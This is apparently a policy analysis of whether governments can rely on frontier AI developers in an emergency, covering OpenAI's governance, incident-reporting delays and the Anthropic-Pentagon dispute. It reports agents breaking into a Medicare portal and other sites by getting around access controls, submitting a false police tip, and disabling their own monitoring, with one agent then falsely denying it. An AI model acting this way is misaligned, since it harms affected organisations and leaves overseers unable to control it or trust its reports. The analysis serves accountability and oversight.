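The nonprofit also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's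 board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

As written, this arrangement is better suited to an emergency than the one in 2023. The old board's most obvious way to intervene was to dismiss the chief executive, which threatened everyone's job and shares. The committee can hold back one model and leave the management in place. The documents are less clear about training runs and models already in use. The committee oversees "model development and deployment" and can require unspecified "mitigation measures", but halting a release is the only measure either attorney general specifies.

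Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but Kolter has since given better evidence against Weissman's view. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a coalition critical of the restructuring, he testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. No one has publicly explained which models were delayed or why. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This suggests that the company is willing to stop, but the decision could as easily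 have been management's as the committee's.

Not For Private Gain's main concern was capacity. As of early September 2026, the committee consisted of part-time directors, and there was no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the business. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards. Taylor, who chaired both, testified that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Part-time directors can delay a planned release when they have weeks to read the test results, but they would find it much harder to decide within an hour whether to withdraw a model that millions of people are using.

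The overlap has since shrunk a little. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced on September 9 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Within a year of the restructuring, Delaware required the nonprofit to have a second director who served only on its board, and Christiano would meet that condition if he stays off the corporation's board. (California's version refers to a "current" director, so it is arguable whether a newcomer counts.) Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behavior they can verify, so he evidently will not take management's assurances on trust.

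The arrangement could also change again. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the nonprofit's board can give up its special shares. The nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a loss of its exclusive right to appoint directors, but this requirement does not cover replacing the chief executive. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might or might not include a dismissal like Altman's. Officials in Washington or London could therefore still learn of such a dismissal from the news.

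### Control of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and would in time choose most of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. Like OpenAI's nonprofit, the trust works mainly by choosing directors. Nobody has yet seen it overrule management in a dispute.

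Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through special shares. Alphabet's leadership could probably enforce an instruction to DeepMind, because DeepMind has no separate owners to appeal to. But DeepMind's leaders can't promise officials anything that Alphabet is unwilling to honor.

Control of xAI is even more personal, since the company is now part of SpaceX, which Musk heads. Altman testified that when OpenAI's other co-founders asked Musk what would happen to control of OpenAI if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, so his account deserves some caution. When one person dominates a company, officials should have little trouble learning who makes its decisions, but they will probably struggle to find anyone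 inside who could correct a bad one.

Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were all moving toward public share offerings. An assessor should check the voting rights again after each offering.

### Two opposite lessons

On a pessimistic reading, the crisis showed that the board's formal authority meant little once staff and investors opposed it. The directors had clear legal power and no shareholder could outvote them, yet their decision lasted less than five days. Sutskever had expected the employees not to "feel strongly either way". If a safety committee ordered a halt that the chief executive and nearly all the engineers thought foolish, it might meet the same resistance. Officials who had negotiated only with the committee would then have an agreement that the committee couldn't carry out.

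The crisis also has an optimistic reading. OpenAI kept operating under three chief executives, with no public sign that anyone lost control of a model, although it delayed its store for custom chatbots. The two sides settled within a week without going to court. Nearly all the staff agreed on a position over a weekend. That ability would be valuable in an emergency if the staff and the government wanted the same thing.

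The pessimistic reading deserves more weight for delegation, because the crisis tested the board's authority directly. It hardly tested the company's ability to handle an emergency, since no model had escaped. A halt would not necessarily fail as the dismissal did. The employees had personal reasons to want Altman back, because his removal endangered a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. They would lose less from a halt to one model, and many of them might welcome it. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and 394 of its employees signed a petition that year supporting the ability to pace AI development.

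Officials could rely more on an overseer to stop a system than to keep it stopped. Altman lost his job at once, and his allies needed days to reverse the decision. A four-day halt could be long enough to contain an agent. The decision about when to resume is more vulnerable, because by then the people who want to restart have had time to organize.

### Questions for an assessor

The answers for OpenAI show how much remains uncertain even at the developer whose control is best documented.

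| Question | Answer for OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who can order a halt? | The management. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its power over training runs and models already in use is less clear. |
| Who can reverse it? | The management can presumably reverse its own halt. The nonprofit's board could reduce the committee's authority, but must first notify California of any material change. |
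| Who can remove the person who gave the order? | The nonprofit's board appoints and removes the corporation's directors, who presumably choose the chief executive. |
| Would staff comply? | Unknown. In 2023 they sided with the chief executive against the board. |
| Who would tell officials if control changed? | California and Delaware must hear of some structural changes in advance. There is no clear duty to tell the federal government or UK AISI about a dismissal. |

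Whether staff would comply is the hardest question to answer from documents. An assessor could ask for the names of the engineers who would carry out a halt, find out whose orders they would follow if the chief executive and the committee disagreed, and run a drill in which the two give conflicting instructions. The company should also name deputies in case key staff resign, as OpenAI's director of research did within hours of the chief executive's firing in 2023.

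Staff also need to be able to object when the dangerous instruction comes from the company's leaders. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. Altman said he had not known about the provision. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the safety committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that the firings and how the company communicated about them have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. They are one side of a dispute over why they were dismissed, so their account is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. But if their former colleagues are afraid, the committee may not hear about a problem in time to use its power to stop a release.

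## Measuring how long governments wait to hear of incidents

Officials depend on the developer to tell them when something has gone wrong. Of the six indicators, the notification delay most closely reflects how the developer would act in an emergency, because an early warning is one of the first things officials would need.

The total delay is hard to interpret unless it is split into three stages. Detection lasts from the incident until the company notices it, and mostly reflects the company's ability. The decision to disclose lasts from then until the company tells someone outside, and mostly reflects its integrity. Government handling lasts from when the message arrives until it reaches somebody with the authority to act. Suppose one company notices a breach within an hour and reports it two months later, while another takes two months to notice a breach and reports it within an hour.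 The total delay is the same, but an official should trust the second company's word far more.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. Early on June 19, Australian time, it gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the portal.

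The Australian case is unusually well documented because a senator asked for the correspondence, and in November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to put together a timeline.

| Stage | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | June 19: the agent enters the portal | By August 12: OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 at most |
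| Decision to disclose | By August 12 | September 10: OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 at least |
| Government handling | September 10 | September 19: the prime minister's office hears | 9 |

The total is 92 days. (The delay before the email was 83 days. Press reports often say 84 because they count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.) The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. It may have noticed earlier, in which case it waited more than 29 days to tell anyone.

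OpenAI discovered the agent's Medicare breach after the fact, when it searched its records of billions of test and training runs. It began that search because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, in July. Without the July incident, the Medicare breach might never have come to light. Australia's own defenses had also missed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

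### Why OpenAI waited

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected organizations. He conceded that the company should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. Wanting to check the facts first is reasonable, because people soon stop reading a company's warnings if it sends out false alarms.

But the extra time did not make the notice accurate. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. In its public statement of September 28, which Gibson quotes, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI could also publish while it investigated, at least when a breach was already public. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, covered OpenAI's official report on the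 Hugging Face incident on August 26, two weeks before Australia heard anything.

OpenAI made things worse by writing to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that OpenAI's security team had not told the company's chief executive about a breach of a foreign government's systems before the meeting.

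The 29-day delay can reasonably be treated as weak evidence of bad faith. OpenAI had made no known promise to notify governments by a deadline, and caution and inexperience explain the delay about as well as reluctance does. The episode is stronger evidence about OpenAI's ability to detect and report incidents, since nobody disputes that the company took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and then failed to find the right person to tell.

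At the hearing, OpenAI said its new measures include notifying the relevant parties immediately and updating them regularly (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). An assessor can use this promise because "immediately" is precise enough to grade. If OpenAI again takes a month to report a breach, it will no longer be able to excuse the delay by saying the situation was new.

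### What happened to the email

The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Its cybersecurity team started to validate the report on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, September 15, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The minister responsible heard at the end of that week. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived.

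In the email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence. Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on September 22. Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing that same day. So the offer apparently went unused for 12 days, and the officials best placed to judge a rogue AI agent were among the last to hear about the incident.

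Some of this was ordinary good practice. An agency has to check a tip before alarming ministers, and the staff had no obvious reason to think this one was special. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, not for recognizing an incident like this one. Because officials were unsure whether the breach was a new kind, they did not consider its wider implications early.

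The length of the delay depends on who in government is counted as the recipient. It was 83 days measured to the inbox, 88 to the Signals Directorate and 92 to the prime minister's office. For an emergency, it is best to measure to the first official who could order a response. In this case that was probably somebody at Services Australia, which could close its own portal, but in a crisis affecting several agencies it would be somebody much more senior.

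Nine days is much shorter than 83, but the proportions could easily reverse in another incident. If an agent were shutting down hospitals, people would notice within minutes, and the remaining delays would come from the company deciding to admit that its model was responsible and the government handling that admission. Those two stages took at least 38 days in the Medicare case, though OpenAI would presumably move faster if people were dying. Slow detection is more dangerous when the harm is hard to notice, for instance if an agent copies itself to outside computers and waits.

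### Two accounts of the harm

The two sides largely agree about what the agent did. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York on September 24, Anthony Albanese said the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. He said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual. Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive", and the government had by then made it public. The portal closed, and the government moved its data to more secure systems.

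OpenAI likewise found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response. It also disclosed activity involving three other bodies: the crime statistics office of New South Wales, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents' conduct there seems to have been milder. At the institute, for example, they apparently downloaded only public material, and their attempts to get around access controls failed.

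The governments and the company differed mainly in emphasis. In its first public reply, quoted by Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had notified the organizations and was providing technical information. The apology came four days after Albanese went public. Kwon later tried to reassure people by calling the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", but an official might find this less reassuring, because a simple intrusion that nobody notices for weeks suggests that a sophisticated one could go unnoticed for longer. Albanese complained mostly about the delay and the public mailbox. The harm would have been the same if OpenAI had phoned him in August, but he was right to complain, since neither side could have known then that the harm was small.

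### Anthropic's report and OpenAI's other cases

Three days after the Sydney hearing, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

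In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

This appears to conflict with what Anthropic had just told the Australians. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, testified that the company had looked for breaches of Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have notified the government of any "within a matter of days or sooner". The police's figure and Orr's claim can both be true if Anthropic took nearly two months to notice the false tip and then told the police promptly. The figure includes both the time to detect the tip and the time to disclose it, so it can't be used to check Orr's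 claim. An assessor should ask Anthropic what date its staff first knew of the tip.

OpenAI has published more cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 by October 16, most from May or June. The public typically waited about four or five months to hear of a case, though the affected organizations may have heard earlier. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. The published cases may each cover several organizations, or outsiders may still be unable to examine many incidents.

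OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records, and it is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. This effort is some evidence that the company wants to know what happened. It also shows how little the company was watching at the time, since it wouldn't need to search a year of old records if live monitoring had worked.

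OpenAI's later disclosure, on October 20, is more encouraging. The company described recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be benign but had no satisfying explanation for it. No outside victim was pressing for an answer, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the cases, so publishing this embarrassing finding is better evidence of candor than an apology to an angry prime minister.

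### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its own work twice that year. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The Hugging Face breach about a month earlier seems the most likely trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause from September 20 to October 1, when the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

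OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training before restarting or soon after. It now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and its strongest models continually test the containment. These changes roughly follow the American agencies' advice on resuming.

The pauses were a real setback for OpenAI, halting its most capable models for 11 days while it was competing with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI chose to pause, and no law or earlier promise is known to have required it to, whereas the June shutdown of Anthropic's models resulted from government restrictions. Anthropic had withdrawn its written promise to pause in February, and OpenAI paused without having written one, so a written promise may be a poor guide to which companies will pause.

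Still, the pauses were a limited sacrifice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days into the second pause, so the halt didn't keep new products from customers. The company was also under heavy scrutiny, and another escape that month would have been disastrous for it. The public knows the reasons for the second pause mainly from OpenAI. Under the grading rule, the pauses are therefore weak evidence of integrity, although they are among the few examples of a frontier developer halting its strongest training. An official could reasonably infer that OpenAI will stop training for a week or two when its own containment has failed, but it is much harder to tell whether the company would withdraw a profitable model for a month on somebody else's word.

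It isn't clear who at OpenAI decided on either pause, or whether any official heard before the public did. By the time OpenAI announced the August pause, its security team had known of the Medicare breach for at least six days, and the company waited another three weeks before emailing Services Australia. Evidently, a company that is willing to pause training is not always willing to report an incident promptly. An official who learned only that training had halted would not have known that there was a breach to deal with in Canberra.

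### What the law requires

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and they are far shorter than the delays above.

| Rule | Deadline | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model; harm from a catastrophe; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk |
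| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Close to California's list, after amendments |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the act; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |

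If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI discovered it on August 12, the company would have had to report it by August 15 under New York's rule, August 17 under the European code's rule for cybersecurity breaches, and August 27 under California's. The September email would have missed the latest of these deadlines by two weeks.

But probably none of these laws applied. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and nobody was hurt in Australia. New York's law was not yet in force. The European duties cover models placed on the EU market, whereas this was an internal experiment with an Australian victim. The American laws would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police either. OpenAI's monitoring cases come closer to California's clause on deception. Whether they meet it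 depends on how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe, which the developer judges first. California keeps individual reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily check how the developer decided.

The laws would not have helped much with the other stages either. Each reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers or recognizes the incident, so a developer that takes 54 days to notice a breach still meets the deadline if it then reports quickly. The reports go to offices in California, New York and Brussels, so an Australian agency with an intruder on its server would depend on one of those offices to pass the report on.

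The Australian review makes a broader recommendation, asking the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour", which could cover an incident that hurt nobody. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The bill expected in 2027 will be a better test of their support, because it was easy to say this to annoyed legislators.

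Such a law should cover near misses because they make up most of the incidents we can learn from. But if a company had to report every odd action by every agent, the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle, and the next message like the Medicare email would wait longer to be read.

### Whether criticism teaches companies to keep quiet

OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australia would probably never have found. It then faced a public rebuke from the prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and an inquiry into possible criminal charges. A company that never searched its old records would have had nothing to report and would look safer today than OpenAI does. On this view, governments ought to trust a developer more when it discloses voluntarily, and punishing it teaches other developers to stay silent.

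Much of this is right. Disclosing something damaging that nobody else was likely to discover is good evidence of integrity, and an assessor who only counted incidents would most trust the developer that had searched for them least. OpenAI and Anthropic should get credit for searching and for publishing what they found. A rival's short list of incidents deserves no credit until it explains how it searched.

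Officials can reasonably criticize the delay despite this objection. Australia complained largely that OpenAI took too long and wrote to the wrong address, both of which a company can correct next time. Penalizing lateness gives companies a reason to report early, but penalizing the breach itself is riskier because it gives a company that has just discovered one a reason to say nothing. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence could have this effect unless prompt reporting counts strongly in the company's favor.

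American aviation has faced the same problem for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule could work for AI incidents, protecting companies that give a first notice within hours. It shouldn't protect a developer that avoids discovering incidents by not monitoring its agents, so the law would also need to require monitoring.

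Officials would also have to tolerate early notices that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's email was wrong about the credentials even after four weeks of investigation, and a notice sent within a day would contain more mistakes. If ministers treat each correction as proof that the company lied, companies will go back to waiting until their lawyers are certain. The two sides could practice by having the developer send a deliberately incomplete test report at three in the morning and measuring how long the report takes to reach someone who can close a portal.

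## Assessing whether governments are reliable partners

A company that expects officials to misunderstand an early, incomplete incident report, or to use it against the company in an unrelated dispute, has good reason to wait for its lawyers before sending it. The grading rule for developers also works for governments, whose promises are often easier to grade because many of them are contracts or laws. The US government matters most, since most frontier developers are American and may check with it before they help anyone else. Its best-documented dispute with a developer is the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

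### The contract and the two forbidden uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to introduce AI across the department.

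Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for military users, who could have Claude analyze foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The Pentagon worked under these limits and did not identify Anthropic as a supply risk until March 2026.

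In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision. On surveillance, he worried that AI could use data about Americans in ways lawmakers had never foreseen, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seemed to. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

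### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential, to take Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out, the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security even though the second treats it as essential.

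Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

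Agencies obeyed within days. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the cyber defense agency CISA, ordered its networks to block Claude for all staff. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used the model. Officials who would help to manage an AI emergency thus lost everyday experience with one of the leading models, at least for a while. (Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March.)

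The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page memo on the risk is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed one.

### The Pentagon's argument

A military that builds a supplier's software into its operations can't switch suppliers in the middle of a fight. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic's restrictions would make Claude fail at such a moment. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the later appeals ruling in the Pentagon's favor, called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

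The danger exists even if Anthropic wishes no one harm, because the company shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and nobody can fully predict what a model will refuse. The Pentagon could keep a version it had already tested, but it would fall behind, and the appeals court held that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems that stay "trapped in amber". A milder failure of this kind had already occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

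Somebody would also have to interpret the limits. It is unclear where "mass surveillance" begins or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous, and an officer might have only minutes to decide. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

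Voters can remove a president but not a company that supplies the government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic replied that it could not make Claude fail during an operation. Once the Pentagon or a contractor installs a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see how people use it. The two limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The government offered no evidence against any of this. By the summer it had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black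 box" AI.

This concession weakens the point about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Any model that replaces Claude will also be a black box.

Anthropic also knew its model's weaknesses better than its customers did. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous weapons as a warning about reliability, like a manufacturer's warning that a missile is unreliable in heavy rain. A manufacturer that gave such a warning would not be taking over military decisions. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend this way, because Anthropic also considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. As for a veto, Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Before the ban, he had told the Pentagon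 that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

Each side has a good argument, but the Pentagon's justifies much less than what the government did. It is a good reason to switch to another model for weapons and intelligence, but not to stop a housing agency from using Claude or a defense contractor from using it for payroll. Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Its evidence shows that it couldn't interfere with an installed model, but the Pentagon would still have depended on Anthropic's choices in training the next one.

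### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
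| Ruling | Unlawful: Judge Lin, San Francisco, August 27 | Lawful: appeals court in Washington, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did skipping the usual procedure matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic got a chance to respond later |

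The courts could rule differently on the label without contradicting each other because Congress defined the risk differently in the two laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower law, but it disagreed with her about why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. She cited the contradictory threats, Michael's friendly email and the government's continuing interest in Anthropic's newest model. The appeals court thought the refused contract term was enough to explain the government's actions. It is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not of why every other agency had to stop as well. Lin's ruling also struck down the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, and the appeals ruling on the second designation did not restore them.

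Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, an industry group, shared some of her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

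On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the second label stands for now.

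### What other developers could learn from it

The ban and the boycott are strong evidence that the government treated Anthropic unfairly. The law clearly limited what Hegseth could do, he publicly announced that he was going further, and a judge documented this. Military necessity doesn't explain measures that reached far beyond the military. A higher court could still change this assessment. The two designations are only moderate evidence of unfair treatment, because the courts disagree about whether a genuine security concern explains them.

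The dispute also raises questions about the government's competence. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation, and that the model might degrade as the company fed it new data. Neither is true of an installed model, which stays the same until somebody replaces it. He may have misunderstood the technology, or he may have written the memo hastily to support a decision that Trump and Hegseth had already announced. Either would be worrying in an official on the White House's AI task force, who would need to know in an emergency which models a company can switch off remotely.

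Michael also cited Anthropic's dealings with the press and its question about the operation abroad as reasons the risk had grown. Holding these against the company could harm readiness more than the label itself. Officials need companies to say in advance which orders they would resist, and to ask when they don't understand what a model is being used for. A developer that has watched this dispute might reasonably keep its doubts to itself until there is an emergency.

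On the other hand, the government punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for reporting an incident, and a company that reported bad news might expect better treatment. Engineers on both sides also apparently kept working together while their leaders fought in court. In April, about a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on its Mythos model before releasing it to anyone outside the company. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, soon began deploying it. Still, it would be unwise to assume that this cooperation would continue during an emergency.

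Anthropic's record in the dispute is better than its record on its promise to pause. It kept two precise commitments, and it estimates that doing so lost it billions of dollars in business. The commitments also won it some admiration, so keeping them is only moderate evidence of integrity. Anthropic's refusal to abandon them did nothing to earn the Pentagon's trust, because the Pentagon did not accept the principles behind them. An official in another department might trust Anthropic more because of the same refusal.

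### Executive Order 14409

Three months after the ban, the administration set up a more cooperative arrangement with the industry as a whole. On June 2, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It allows developers to voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The benchmarks officials use to assess models are classified, as are the thresholds that bring a model into the scheme. The order also rules out any new requirement for a license or advance clearance to develop or release a model, so when the 30 days are over, officials who dislike what they found can advise the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to require it.

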